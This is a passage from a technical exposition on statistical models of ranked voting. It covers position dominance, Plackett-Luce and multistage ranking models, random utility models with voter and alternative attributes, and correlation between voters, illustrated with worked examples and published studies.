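*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) reports results from another collection of 480 generated elections, 264 of which had a Condorcet winner. The Borda winner's score varied smoothly across the map, as expected, because it depends only on the matrix. Elections with and without a Condorcet winner could lie close together. But the best Copeland score tended to be high even in elections without a Condorcet winner, so the map gives a fair indication of how close an election is to having one.

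### Position dominance

Alternative a *position-dominates* b if, for every k below m, more voters place a in their top k than place b there. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah introduced this idea in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2015) and compared it to first-order stochastic dominance, where one random quantity is more likely than another to exceed any given threshold.

To check for position dominance, we add up each row of the matrix from the left. In the Plackett-Luce example, the probabilities of ranking first are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 for a, b and c, and the probabilities of ranking in the top two are 0.85, 0.73 and 0.42. The order is the same in both cases, so in a large enough electorate a would position-dominate b, and b would position-dominate c.

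An alternative that position-dominates another gets a higher score under every positional rule, because the points for each place can be written as a sum of steps. Under Borda with three alternatives, for example, a voter gives one point to each of her top two alternatives and another point to her first choice. Other positional rules differ only in the sizes of the steps, so an alternative that leads in every top-k count also leads in the total.

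Position dominance cannot form cycles, but it often leaves a pair unordered. Among the 21 voters, the top-one counts for a, b and c are 8, 6 and 7, while the top-two counts are 10, 17 and 15. Every pair changes order between the two counts, so no alternative dominates another, and different scoring rules can rank any of the pairs in opposite orders.

Caragiannis and his coauthors call a rule *position-dominance consistent* if it returns the order of position dominance whenever that order is complete. All positional scoring rules qualify, as does Bucklin's rule, which ranks alternatives by the smallest k for which a majority of voters place them in the top k. But no rule can qualify if it always returns the majority order when that order is complete and acyclic. They showed this with an example of 11 voters, in which 4 rank the alternatives abc, 2 bac, 3 bca and 2 cab. The majority order is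 abc, since a beats both rivals by 6 to 5 and b beats c by 9 to 2. But b leads a by 5 to 4 in first places and by 9 to 8 in the top two, and a leads c in both counts, so the order of position dominance is bac.

The matrix also doesn't show which complete ranking is most common. This matters when we know that voters are more likely to submit rankings closer to the true one but don't know how to measure closeness. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, in *Modal Ranking*, proved that no position-dominance consistent rule is accurate in the limit for every such noise model, but that choosing the most frequent ranking is accurate in the limit for all of them. With more than a few alternatives, however, it may take an enormous number of voters before any ranking appears twice.

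### When higher mean utility is not enough

In Plackett-Luce and in Thurstone's model with equal variances, an alternative with a higher mean utility also has a better distribution of rank positions. If a has a higher mean than b and the noise is independent and identically distributed, each possible voter has an equally likely twin whose noise terms for a and b are exchanged. If the voter places b in her top k, her twin must place a in the top k, because a has a higher utility for the twin than b had for the voter, b has a lower utility for the twin than a had for the voter, and the other utilities are unchanged. So a is in the top k at least as often as b, and strictly more often if the noise can take any value.

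The proof also works with correlated noise, as long as swapping the noise terms of a and b leaves the joint distribution unchanged. It works with independent noise of different shapes too, as long as a's utility is more likely than b's to exceed every threshold, which a higher mean alone does not guarantee.

Suppose a's utility is 0.1 with negligible noise, while the utilities of b and c are independent and standard normal. Then a ranks above each of the others with probability Φ(0.1), or 0.54. It ranks above both, and so comes first, with probability 0.54², or 0.29, while b and c each come first with probability 0.35.

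| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

In a large electorate, candidate a would be the Condorcet winner and would win under Borda and veto, but would come last under plurality. It does not position-dominate its rivals because it is ranked first less often than they are, although it is ranked in the top two more often. Candidate a could be someone everyone finds mildly acceptable, while b and c are each loved by some voters and hated by others.

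The effect grows with the number of rivals. With nine rivals like b and c, a has the highest mean and beats each rival with probability 0.54. But a comes first for only 0.4 percent of voters, while each rival comes first for about 11 percent. So in a location family whose noise differs between alternatives, ranking alternatives by mean utility can give a very different order from ranking them by first places.

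### Ranking in stages

In Plackett-Luce, voters fill the places from the top down with the same weights at every stage. In 1986 Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci defined a broader class of *multistage models*, which break the ranking process into a series of independent stages (Gormley and Murphy, 2008, *A mixture of experts model for rank data*). The Mallows model can also be built this way. If the central ranking is abc and φ is 1/2, the voter puts a, b or c first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, then chooses whichever of the remaining two is higher in the central ranking with probability 2/3. The probability of abc is therefore 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, as before.

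Voters might choose their lower places less carefully. William Benter, who bet on horse races, proposed a model in 1994 that raises the weights to a power α at each stage, where α is 1 for first place and between 0 and 1 for later places. At α = 0, the voter is equally likely to pick any of the remaining options. If a, b and c have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and α = 1/2 for second place, a voter who ranks a first will rank b second with probability √2/(√2 + 1), or 0.59, instead of 0.67. The first column of the matrix does not change, but c's probability of coming last falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

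Voters might also apply Luce's rule from the bottom, as in the previous section. To keep the pairwise probabilities the same, the weights for being picked as worst must be proportional to 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The chances of coming last are then 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, instead of 0.15, 0.27 and 0.58, and a's chance of coming first rises from 0.50 to 0.53. So the pairwise probabilities don't determine the rank-position matrix. It is also true that the matrix doesn't determine the pairwise probabilities.

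De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, trace this difference to an identity that holds for any distribution over rankings. The probability that c comes last of three is

P(c last) = 1 − P(c beats a) − P(c beats b) + P(c first).

The final term adds back the rankings in which c beats both rivals, which were subtracted twice. In the example this gives 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 + 1/6 = 7/12, but Luce's rule for worst choices gives 6/11. De Palma and Kilani proved that the two probabilities agree for every alternative only if all the weights are equal. Luce and Patrick Suppes had reached a similar result in 1965 by assuming that voters build their rankings by independent successive choices, both from the top and from the bottom. De Palma and Kilani needed to assume only that best and worst choices come from the same distribution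 over rankings.

The *extended Plackett-Luce model*, which Cristina Mollica and Luca Tardella proposed in 2014, allows the places to be filled in any order and estimates that order from the data. A voter might choose her favourite, then her least favourite, and then fill the places in between. The weights become harder to interpret, because a large weight means only that an alternative tends to be chosen early, for whichever place is filled next. If the voter fills the first place, then the last, then the middle, weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c make acb the most probable ranking, because b tends to be chosen second and so is ranked last.

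A person ranking seven alternatives can fill the places in 5,040 different orders. In *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model*, Mollica and Tardella (2018) allow only the 64 orders in which each step fills the best or worst place still open. They analysed 130 students' rankings of seven sports and found two groups with opposite tastes in team and individual sports. The probability that one group filled the places from top to bottom was 0.9996. For the other group, the most likely order, with a probability of 0.66, was the top three places, then the last, then the rest.

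These groups had only 59 and 71 members, and the method is not very reliable with so few rankings. When Mollica and Tardella simulated 50 rankings from a known order, they recovered that order 56 percent of the time with five alternatives and 21 percent of the time with ten. With 1,000 rankings, they recovered it 100 and 81 percent of the time.

Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020), in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, dropped the restriction to best and worst places. From 83 students' rankings of five words by how strongly each was associated with "song", they estimated a probability of 0.99 for filling the places in the order third, second, first, fourth, fifth. That is an odd way to fill in a ranking, and they warn against taking the order literally as a mental process.

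The extra flexibility improved the fit. Johnson and colleagues compared each entry of the rank-position matrix with the model's prediction, and found that ordinary Plackett-Luce was off by 0.34 for the word "score" in third place. The extended model also changed the collective ranking. The most probable ranking under ordinary Plackett-Luce began with "instrument" and then "solo", and the extended model reversed these two words.

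The other example was Formula One, where nobody chooses the finishing order. Lewis Hamilton won 11 of the 21 races in the 2018 season and finished in the top ten in all but one. The extended model predicted 10.4 wins, while ordinary Plackett-Luce predicted only 5.2 because it must use a single weight to account for both his wins and his one finish outside the top ten. If his weight were large enough to win 11 races, and the other 19 drivers were equally strong, his chance of finishing outside the top ten would be about one in 9,000 per race. Models that work from the bottom up generally fit these results better, and the later stages of the estimated order ran from the bottom up.

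### Are lower places noisier?

Gormley and Murphy tested Benter's idea on a poll taken a month before the 1997 Irish presidential election, in which about 1,100 people ranked some or all of five candidates. After allowing for four blocs of voters with different preferences, they estimated powers of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99 for second, third and fourth place. This suggests that people chose their lower places as carefully as their first. But the standard errors were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, so people may have taken moderately less care over the lower places. Gormley and Murphy report that the powers differed from 1 in their earlier work with more candidates, and suggest that people are less certain when they have more to rank.

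Lower places can look noisy simply because the model leaves out what the voter has already chosen. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, address this with *contextual repeated selection*. As in Plackett-Luce, the voter repeatedly picks the best remaining alternative, but an alternative's appeal depends on which others remain. The probability of choosing x from a set S is proportional to exp(Σ u(x, z)), where the sum runs over the other members z of S. If u(x, z) is negative, x becomes more attractive once the voter has ranked z. For example, after ranking one candidate of her party, a voter can become more likely to rank another next.

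The full model has m(m − 1) parameters, one for each ordered pair of alternatives, so Seshadri and colleagues usually worked with a compressed version that describes each alternative with two short lists of numbers. They fitted it to part of each data set and measured the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on the rest.

| Data | Plackett-Luce | Contextual repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
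| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 |

For sushi, the difference of 0.77 means that the contextual model gave a typical new ranking about twice the probability that Plackett-Luce did. Assigning equal probability to all rankings of the ten kinds of sushi would score 15.10, and the contextual model improved on that score by about twice as much as Plackett-Luce did. On one of the eight data sets or collections tested, the contextual model did no better than Plackett-Luce.

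In the three Irish elections, the contextual model predicted first choices about as well as Plackett-Luce and the next few choices better. It also predicted third choices better than fourth choices, even though voters have more candidates to choose from when making their third choice. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. If so, much of what looks like noise in second and third choices is party loyalty, which a single set of weights for the whole electorate cannot represent.

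## How attributes of voters and alternatives enter the utilities

One way to represent party loyalty is to let the mean utilities differ between voters. Surveys often record attributes of each voter, such as age or opinion of the government, and analysts usually know some attributes of the alternatives, such as a candidate's party or a product's price. In a *general random utility model* (GRUM), the mean utilities depend on both kinds of attributes.

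### The model and an example

Azari Soufiani and colleagues write voter i's utility for alternative j as

Uᵢⱼ = δⱼ + xᵢBzⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

The *intrinsic utility* δⱼ is the same for every voter. The numerical lists xᵢ and zⱼ contain the voter's K attributes and the alternative's L attributes, respectively. The noise εᵢⱼ is independent across voters and alternatives. The mean utility, θ in the earlier models, is now δⱼ + xᵢBzⱼ and varies from voter to voter.

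The matrix B has a row for each voter attribute and a column for each alternative attribute. Multiplying xᵢ by B gives the voter's weights on the L alternative attributes. Multiplying each weight by the matching entry of zⱼ and adding up the products gives the value she places on the alternative's attributes. In a model of sushi preferences, the entry for age and price measures how much the weight on price changes with age. If it is positive, high prices put off older diners less than younger ones.

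All voters share the same B, which keeps the model small. With four voter attributes, three alternative attributes and ten alternatives, there are 12 entries in B and nine differences between intrinsic utilities, or 21 numbers in total. Separate mean utilities for 20 kinds of voter would take 180. The model can also predict the ranking of a voter who didn't submit one, using only her attributes. But the analyst has to assume that the effects are linear. Without any attributes, the middle term vanishes, leaving an ordinary random utility model, which is Plackett-Luce with weights e^δ if the noise is Gumbel.

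Suppose three candidates disagree about public spending. Candidate a wants to move it to the cities (z = 1), c wants to move it to the countryside (z = −1), and b would not move it (z = 0). Voters live either in a city (x = 1) or in the countryside (x = −1). Let B be 0.5, let the intrinsic utilities of a, b and c be 0, 0.2 and 0, and let the noise be Gumbel. A city voter's mean utility for a is 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The other means are calculated the same way, and Luce's rule converts the means into each candidate's probability of being ranked first.

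| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility, city voters | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| First place, city voters | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Mean utility, rural voters | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First place, rural voters | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

### What rankings can identify

Only the differences between a voter's utilities affect her ranking, so a voter attribute matters only if it changes some utilities more than others. If living in a city raised a voter's utility for every candidate by the same amount, it would not change her ranking. For the same reason, adding a constant to every candidate's z does not affect rankings.

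The intrinsic utilities can include the effect of anything about an alternative that all voters value alike. If everyone dislikes expensive sushi to the same degree, the model can express this through a common weight on price or through lower values of δ for the expensive kinds, and ranking data cannot distinguish the two. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) leaves out δ. Its sushi analysis gives every voter an extra attribute that always equals 1, and the row of B for this attribute contains the common weights. Leaving out δ makes it possible to estimate the common weight on price, but two kinds of sushi with the same recorded attributes must then have the same mean utility.

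Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, keep both the separate utilities and the attribute effects, and assume that most attributes have no effect. They prove exactly when the effects are identifiable. The condition depends on the *Kruskal rank* of a table of attributes, which is the largest k such that no attribute in any set of k is a linear combination of the others in that set.

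The values of δ also depend on where the attribute scales start, because they describe a voter whose attributes are all zero. In the example, b has the highest δ. If the analyst codes rural voters as 0 and city voters as 1, the same probabilities require B = 1 and δ values of −0.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for c, so c now has the highest δ. Both versions fit any data equally well. An analyst who wants to use δ as the group's ranking therefore has to decide what kind of voter zero should represent. Centring each attribute on its average is usually more sensible than keeping the survey's coding.

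The scale of the utilities is arbitrary too, so a B of 0.5 has meaning only relative to the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28 if it is standard Gumbel. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, an effect of similar size would be about 0.39. Comparing coefficients between groups of voters is therefore risky, because a group that ranks carelessly has smaller coefficients and looks like a group with weak preferences. Ratios of coefficients within a group don't have this problem.

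Even with a baseline and a scale fixed, there may be too few alternatives to separate the effects of their attributes. Zhao and colleagues proved that their model is identifiable if and only if the voters' attributes are linearly independent across the sample and the alternatives' attributes, measured relative to one baseline alternative, are also linearly independent. An identifiable model with m alternatives can therefore include at most m − 1 attributes of those alternatives, however many voters there are.

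Their example has two buyers, with incomes of 0.5 and 1 on a normalized scale, and two cars. The first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5. If the coefficients of B are −1 for price and 8/3 for fuel economy, the poorer buyer's utility for the first car is 0.2 below her utility for the second, and the richer buyer's is 0.4 below. Coefficients of 1 and 0 give the same differences. Yet under the first set of coefficients a high price puts buyers off, especially richer ones, while under the second a high price attracts them and fuel economy is irrelevant. The two sets give the same difference in utility between these cars for every possible buyer, so adding buyers would not show which set is right. Adding a third car could, as long as its attributes do not lie on a straight line with those of the other two.

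The condition on voters is easy to meet. When Zhao and colleagues drew ten voters at random from a survey of sushi preferences, the model was not identifiable in at most 0.23 percent of draws.

An identifiable effect can still lack a finite estimate in a particular sample. Azari Soufiani and colleagues require an identifiable linear model. They also require that, for every way of dividing the alternatives into two groups, some voter ranks a member of the first group above a member of the second. This second condition comes from models without attributes, and it looks too weak for models with them. If every city voter submits abc and every rural voter submits cba, the condition holds, but a larger B always makes these rankings more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. This problem is most likely in small samples with many attributes.

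### Why a mixed electorate breaks IIA

With Gumbel noise, each voter's choices in the example satisfy IIA. The odds that a city voter chooses a over b are e^0.3, or 1.35, whether or not c is running. For a rural voter, the odds are e^(−0.7), or 0.50.

Suppose that half the electorate lives in cities. If only a and b run, a gets 45.3 percent of the vote and b gets 54.7 percent, so the odds of a against b are 0.83. If c joins, a gets 32.4 percent and b gets 35.1 percent, and the odds rise to 0.92. This happens because c wins 47 percent of rural voters, who prefer b to a by two to one, but only 17 percent of city voters. So b loses a larger share of its votes than a does, and IIA fails for the electorate as a whole even though it holds for each voter.

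The same thing happens in full rankings. Voters place a above b on 45 percent of all ballots, but on only 40 percent of those that rank c first, because 73 percent of c's supporters are rural. Under a Plackett-Luce model without attributes, the two percentages would be equal.

Attributes can therefore capture some of the correlation between utilities that would otherwise require correlated noise, and the analyst does not have to sort the alternatives into nests. But they only capture correlation that comes from differences between voters, so the red bus/blue bus problem remains among commuters with the same recorded attributes.

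### Attributes that the analyst cannot see

Suppose the analyst does not know where the voters live. The weight on z is then random to her, equal to 0.5 for half the voters and −0.5 for the other half. More generally, we can replace a voter's weights xᵢB with xᵢB + vᵢ, where vᵢ is an unobserved taste with some assumed distribution. Economists call this a *random coefficients* model, and mixed logit is the version with Gumbel noise. The unobserved tastes act like noise that is correlated across alternatives. In the example, the utilities of a and c have a correlation of −0.13 across voters, because living in a city raises one and lowers the other.

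The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes used random coefficients in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), which became a standard reference for estimating demand. Their model also allows for attributes that buyers can see but the analyst cannot, such as a car's prestige. These attributes tend to raise both demand and price, so leaving them out makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. In a GRUM, δ accounts for such attributes if all voters value them equally, but nothing in the model accounts for those that voters value differently.

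Azari Soufiani and colleagues describe the GRUM as the special case of the Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes model in which the analyst observes all the attributes. They left out hidden attributes so that they could choose the noise distribution more freely. Existing methods for the more general model worked only with Gumbel noise, and most research using that model studied aggregate quantities such as demand curves.

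Rankings are much more informative than market shares about hidden tastes. In the example, the candidates' shares of first places are 32, 35 and 32 percent, which a Plackett-Luce model without attributes can reproduce exactly. That model predicts that 52 percent of a's supporters will rank b second, but the true figure is 60 percent because most of a's supporters live in cities and like c least. Second choices would therefore reveal the hidden attribute, while first choices from the full list would not. The disadvantage of random coefficients is that the analyst has to choose a distribution for the tastes and average over it for every voter, which usually takes simulation.

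### Voter types

The analyst could instead assume that there are only a few types of voter. Azari Soufiani, Diao and colleagues, in *Generalized Random Utility Models with Multiple Types* (2013), give each type its own version of the matrix B, while the intrinsic utilities remain common to all. The analyst does not observe anyone's type, so the probability of a ranking is an average over the types, weighted by their shares of the population. Under this model, for example, a rich and a poor household that both lose their first choices can differ in how likely they are to turn to the same replacement.

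Their proof of identifiability relies on voter attributes. If these vary continuously over an interval, the alternatives' attributes are linearly independent relative to a baseline, and the noise belongs to a class that includes the normal distribution, then rankings determine the number of types, their shares and their matrices. Real samples only approximate this, so they ran simulations with 200 voters and ten alternatives. The method's 95 percent intervals for the number of types contained the true number 93 percent of the time, and its 60 percent intervals did so 61 percent of the time.

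They then fitted the model to 100 random samples of 200 people from the sushi survey. The average log posterior, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, was −2,880 with one type, −2,849 with two, −2,819 with three and −2,850 with four. Three types did best, but sushi eaters need not fall into exactly three types. The improvement in fit from an extra type grows with the sample while a fixed penalty does not, so the full survey of 5,000 people might support more. Two of the four voter attributes were code numbers for regions and prefectures, and it makes little sense to treat these as quantities, as a linear model does. Better geographical variables might have left less variation for the types to explain.

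Attributes can also predict which type a voter belongs to, instead of changing her utilities directly. Gormley and Murphy took this approach with the 1997 Irish presidential poll. Each of their four blocs has its own weights for the five candidates, and a voter's probability of belonging to each bloc depends on her age and her satisfaction with the government. The oldest voters had less than a hundredth of the youngest voters' odds of being in the bloc that favoured Adi Roche, a liberal, rather than the most conservative bloc. The main opposition party backed Mary Banotti. Compared with people who had no opinion of the government, dissatisfied voters had 3.5 times the odds of being in her bloc rather than the conservative one, and satisfied voters had 0.35 times the odds. Both effects were only just statistically significant.

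*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) compares four ways of using the attributes in this poll. The table shows the model of each kind with the lowest (best) Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters.

| What the attributes affect | Blocs | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc membership | 4 | 8,491 |
| Bloc membership and preferences within blocs | 3 | 8,512 |
| Nothing | 3 | 8,513 |
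| Preferences within blocs | 1 | 8,528 |

The model in the last row has a single bloc whose weights depend on satisfaction with the government, so it is the closest of the four to a GRUM. It did worse than the model that ignores the attributes and allows three blocs. For this electorate, letting voters of the same age and opinions differ seems to have mattered more than letting the weights vary with the attributes. The winning model is also restrictive, because a young and an old voter in the same bloc must have the same mean utilities.

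Zhao and colleagues combined types and attributes in one model and tested how well it predicted pairwise preferences in the sushi survey. They trained it on 4,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000, using only the top few places of each ranking in some runs. With one type, adding voter attributes always improved the predictions. With two or three types, it helped only if the rankings contained at least the top five places. With shorter rankings and more types, it could make the predictions worse, which they explain as overfitting. With four voter attributes and four alternative attributes, each type has 16 coefficients, so three types have 48, and a first choice alone gives little information about them.

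The parameters are also harder to identify with several types. Zhao and colleagues proved that almost all parameter values are identifiable, apart from the labels of the types, when there are two types and at least four alternatives. The question was still open for three or more types, even without attributes.

Giving each type of voter separate weights also requires many parameters when there are many alternatives. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) reduces the number by sorting the alternatives into blocks that share a weight. Three types of voter and 100 alternatives would normally require 300 weights, but with five blocks there are only 15. Block membership acts like an unobserved attribute of the alternatives. The drawback is that the model treats all alternatives within a block as equally attractive.

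### Attributes as positions in a space

Attributes can also be coordinates. In the *Euclidean preference model*, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and each voter prefers the alternatives nearer to her. If utility falls with the square of the distance, multiplying out the square shows that this is a GRUM:

−β|xᵢ − zⱼ|² = −β|xᵢ|² + 2βxᵢ·zⱼ − β|zⱼ|².

The first term is the same for all alternatives, so it drops out. The second is the attribute term, with 2β in place of B, and the third is an intrinsic utility. For the positions in our example and β = 0.25, B is 0.5 and b has an intrinsic advantage of 0.25, close to the 0.2 in the example. So a candidate can have a high δ merely for standing in the middle, and we should not take δ as a measure of quality.

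If the positions are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them from the rankings. Gormley and Murphy report that one or two dimensions were enough to model both the 1997 presidential election and the 2002 general election in Ireland. The resulting map of the electorate is easier to understand than a table of coefficients. But rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change any distances, so the axes have no inherent meaning and the analyst has to interpret them. Each voter also has her own coordinates, and a ranking of five candidates provides little information for estimating them.

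Distances may not describe real voters well. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites an analysis by Marc Henry and Ismael Mourifié which suggests that the model is inconsistent with voting data. In our example, b is between a and c, so nobody could rank it last without noise, but with Gumbel noise it comes last on 26 percent of ballots. The noise makes the model compatible with voters who dislike the centre, but doesn't explain why they dislike it.

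*Bayesian Analysis of Wandering Vector Models for Displaying Ranking Data* (Yu and Chan, 2001) estimates the *wandering vector model*, which represents voters by directions instead of points. Each voter draws a vector from a normal distribution, and her utility for an alternative is how far the alternative lies along that vector, plus normal noise. If she likes an attribute, she always wants more of it. This is plausible for picture quality in a camera but less so for sweetness or political ideology, where most people have an ideal amount. A GRUM can represent either pattern, because δ can favour alternatives in the middle.

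### Models that start from rankings

Several recent models use attributes without assuming linear effects, a complete order or a particular form of noise. The random preference model of Ghaderi and colleagues is a distribution over rankings shaped by the attributes. Each set of attribute weights orders the alternatives, so each ranking corresponds to a region of possible weights. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(σφ), where φ measures how well the weights in its region explain the observed choices on average. If σ is zero, all rankings are equally likely, and a larger σ gives the attributes more influence.

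They tested the model on 1,915 choices from 30 sets of three hypothetical cameras, which differed in picture quality and zoom. After training on 24 of the sets, the most accurate version predicted 63 percent of the choices from the other six, compared with 44 percent for a standard logit model. With only 12 sets for training, the figures were 62 and 42 percent. These are large improvements, but the comparison did not include mixed logit or a model with voter types, so some of the gain may come from letting people have different tastes. The method is also slower, needing about 17 minutes of sampling with 24 sets, while the logit model took seven seconds.

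*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) keeps Gumbel scores, which attributes shift much as they do in Plackett-Luce, but it models the underlying preferences as a partial order, in which some pairs of alternatives are unordered. This seems more realistic for long lists, where few people have compared every pair.

Whether to give up the linear form depends largely on the amount of data. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) compares a flexible model to a linear Plackett-Luce model, using simulations with four alternatives and five voter attributes. In one setting, the true model had Gumbel noise, as Plackett-Luce assumes, but nonlinear attribute effects. With 500 rankings, Plackett-Luce still did better than the flexible model. With 2,000 the two were close, and with 10,000 the flexible model did better on all four measures of accuracy.

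## When different voters' rankings are independent

The models so far give the probability of one voter's ranking. To get the probability of a whole profile, analysts usually multiply the voters' probabilities together:

P(R₁, …, Rₙ | Θ, x₁, …, xₙ) = P(R₁ | Θ, x₁) × … × P(Rₙ | Θ, xₙ).

Here Rᵢ is voter i's ranking, xᵢ is her list of attributes, and Θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the intrinsic utilities and the matrix B in a GRUM. Azari Soufiani and colleagues obtain this product by assuming that the noise is independent across voters as well as across alternatives. This is the *conditional independence of voters*, which means that anyone who knows Θ and a voter's attributes learns nothing more about her ranking from other people's rankings.

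Independence between voters and independence between alternatives are separate assumptions. Probit with correlated noise, nested logit and mixed logit all allow a voter's utilities for different alternatives to be correlated, but in their usual form they still multiply the probabilities of different voters' rankings.

### Two voters and two alternatives

The table shows how often two voters both choose A in four situations, and what we would get by multiplying their separate probabilities.

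| The two voters | Both choose A | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and independent, each choosing A half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent with different attributes, choosing A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| From one group, whose members all choose A with probability 0.9 or all with probability 0.1, each equally likely | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| From one group known to choose A with probability 0.9, but one voter copies the other half the time | 0.855 | 0.81 |

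Plackett-Luce without attributes treats voters as identical and independent. A GRUM lets their probabilities differ but still multiplies them.

Two votes from the same group are not independent when we don't know which way the group leans. Each voter chooses A with probability 0.9 if the group leans towards A and 0.1 if it leans towards B, which averages to 0.5. Both choose A with probability 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, which averages to 0.41, not the 0.25 we get by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5. If we see one of them choose A, the probability that the other does too rises from 0.50 to 0.82. Once we know which way the group leans, the votes are independent and we can multiply their probabilities.

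If one voter copies the other, their votes remain dependent even when we know how the group leans. The copier still chooses A 90 percent of the time, but the two agree more often than their separate probabilities imply, so no value of Θ in the product formula gives the correct joint probabilities.

### Unobserved attributes

Unobserved attributes do not make voters correlated if each voter's attributes are drawn independently. Suppose the two voters come from two groups, each of which leans towards A or B independently of the other. The four combinations are equally likely, so the probability that both voters choose A is (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01)/4 = 0.25. Their votes are independent, even though the analyst knows no more about them than about the pair from one group.

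The same is true of the city and rural voters in the previous section. A city voter places a above b with probability 0.574 and a rural voter with probability 0.332, so a random voter does so with probability 0.453. Two voters drawn at random from the whole electorate both place a above b with probability 0.453², or 0.205. For two neighbours, who live either both in the city or both in the countryside, the probability is 0.220. The correlation between neighbours' votes is about 0.06, and it disappears if the analyst records where they live.

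Voters' rankings can therefore be dependent only if something connects the voters. Their attributes may be linked, as with neighbours or spouses. They may share a shock, such as a scandal that lowers everyone's utility for a candidate. Or they may interact, so that one voter's opinion changes another's. The random tastes in a mixed logit model don't connect voters, because the model draws each voter's tastes independently.

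### Exchangeable voters

Voters are *exchangeable* if swapping rankings among them leaves the probability of the profile unchanged. Voters whose rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are the two voters from one group. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that if a sequence of exchangeable voters can be extended indefinitely and stay exchangeable, their rankings behave as if we drew a distribution over rankings at random and then drew each voter's ranking independently from it.

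With two alternatives, that distribution is the distribution of a single number α, the probability of choosing A. If α has mean p, the correlation between any two votes is Var(α)/(p(1 − p)). In the example α is 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. This correlation can never be negative. Votes in a small exchangeable group can be negatively correlated, for instance if a coin toss decides which of two voters picks A while the other picks B. But such a pattern cannot extend to an unlimited number of voters.

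Exchangeability may describe what an observer knows rather than how alike the voters are. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) mention an observer who has no information distinguishing one voter from another and so treats them symmetrically, even if they differ.

A model in which voters influence one another can also be exchangeable. Suppose an urn contains one ball marked A and one marked B. Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another ball of the same kind, so every vote makes the next one more likely to match. The first two voters both choose A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability would also be 1/3 if each voter independently chose A with probability α, where α is drawn once for all voters, uniformly between 0 and 1. The two models agree for any number of voters, so nobody could tell from the votes alone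 whether voters influenced one another in this way or shared an unknown α.

An analyst cannot tell from a single profile that α might have been different. A thousand votes from a group that leans 0.9 towards A look exactly like a thousand independent votes with p = 0.9, so the product likelihood fits them well. The analyst needs several groups or several elections to detect a shock that all voters share, and needs to know who is connected to whom to detect dependence between particular voters.

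### Effective sample size

Even weak correlation matters when there are many voters, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of voters. If each of n voters chooses A with probability p and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of A's vote share is

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The variance for independent voters is p(1 − p)/n, and adding the covariances of all pairs of voters multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The vote share therefore varies as much as it would with n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters, a number called the *effective sample size*. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, it is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. With a million voters it is still about 20, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

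If p is one half, the standard error of the vote share among 1,000 voters is 1.6 percentage points when they vote independently and 11.3 points when ρ is 0.05. Correlation increases the standard error by the same factor for the average of any score computed from each ranking, such as an alternative's Borda score, if ρ is the correlation between two voters' scores.

Correlation reduces the effective sample size less when it is confined to small clusters. If the 1,000 voters come from 100 unrelated families of ten, and ρ is 0.05 within families and zero between them, the effective sample size is 1,000/1.45, or about 690.

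If the electorate's composition is fixed, differences in voters' attributes reduce the variation in the share who place a above b. The standard deviation of that share is 1.53 percentage points with exactly 500 city and 500 rural voters, compared with 1.57 points for 1,000 identical voters with the same average probability of placing a above b.

Whether to use the larger standard error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If a scandal has moved everyone's utilities and she wants to know what the electorate thinks today, the scandal's effect is part of what she is measuring, and the standard errors from the product likelihood are appropriate for a random sample. If she wants to predict the next election or find out which candidate is better, the scandal is an error that all the votes share. Those standard errors are then far too small, and polling more people will not help much.

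### How correlated are real voters?

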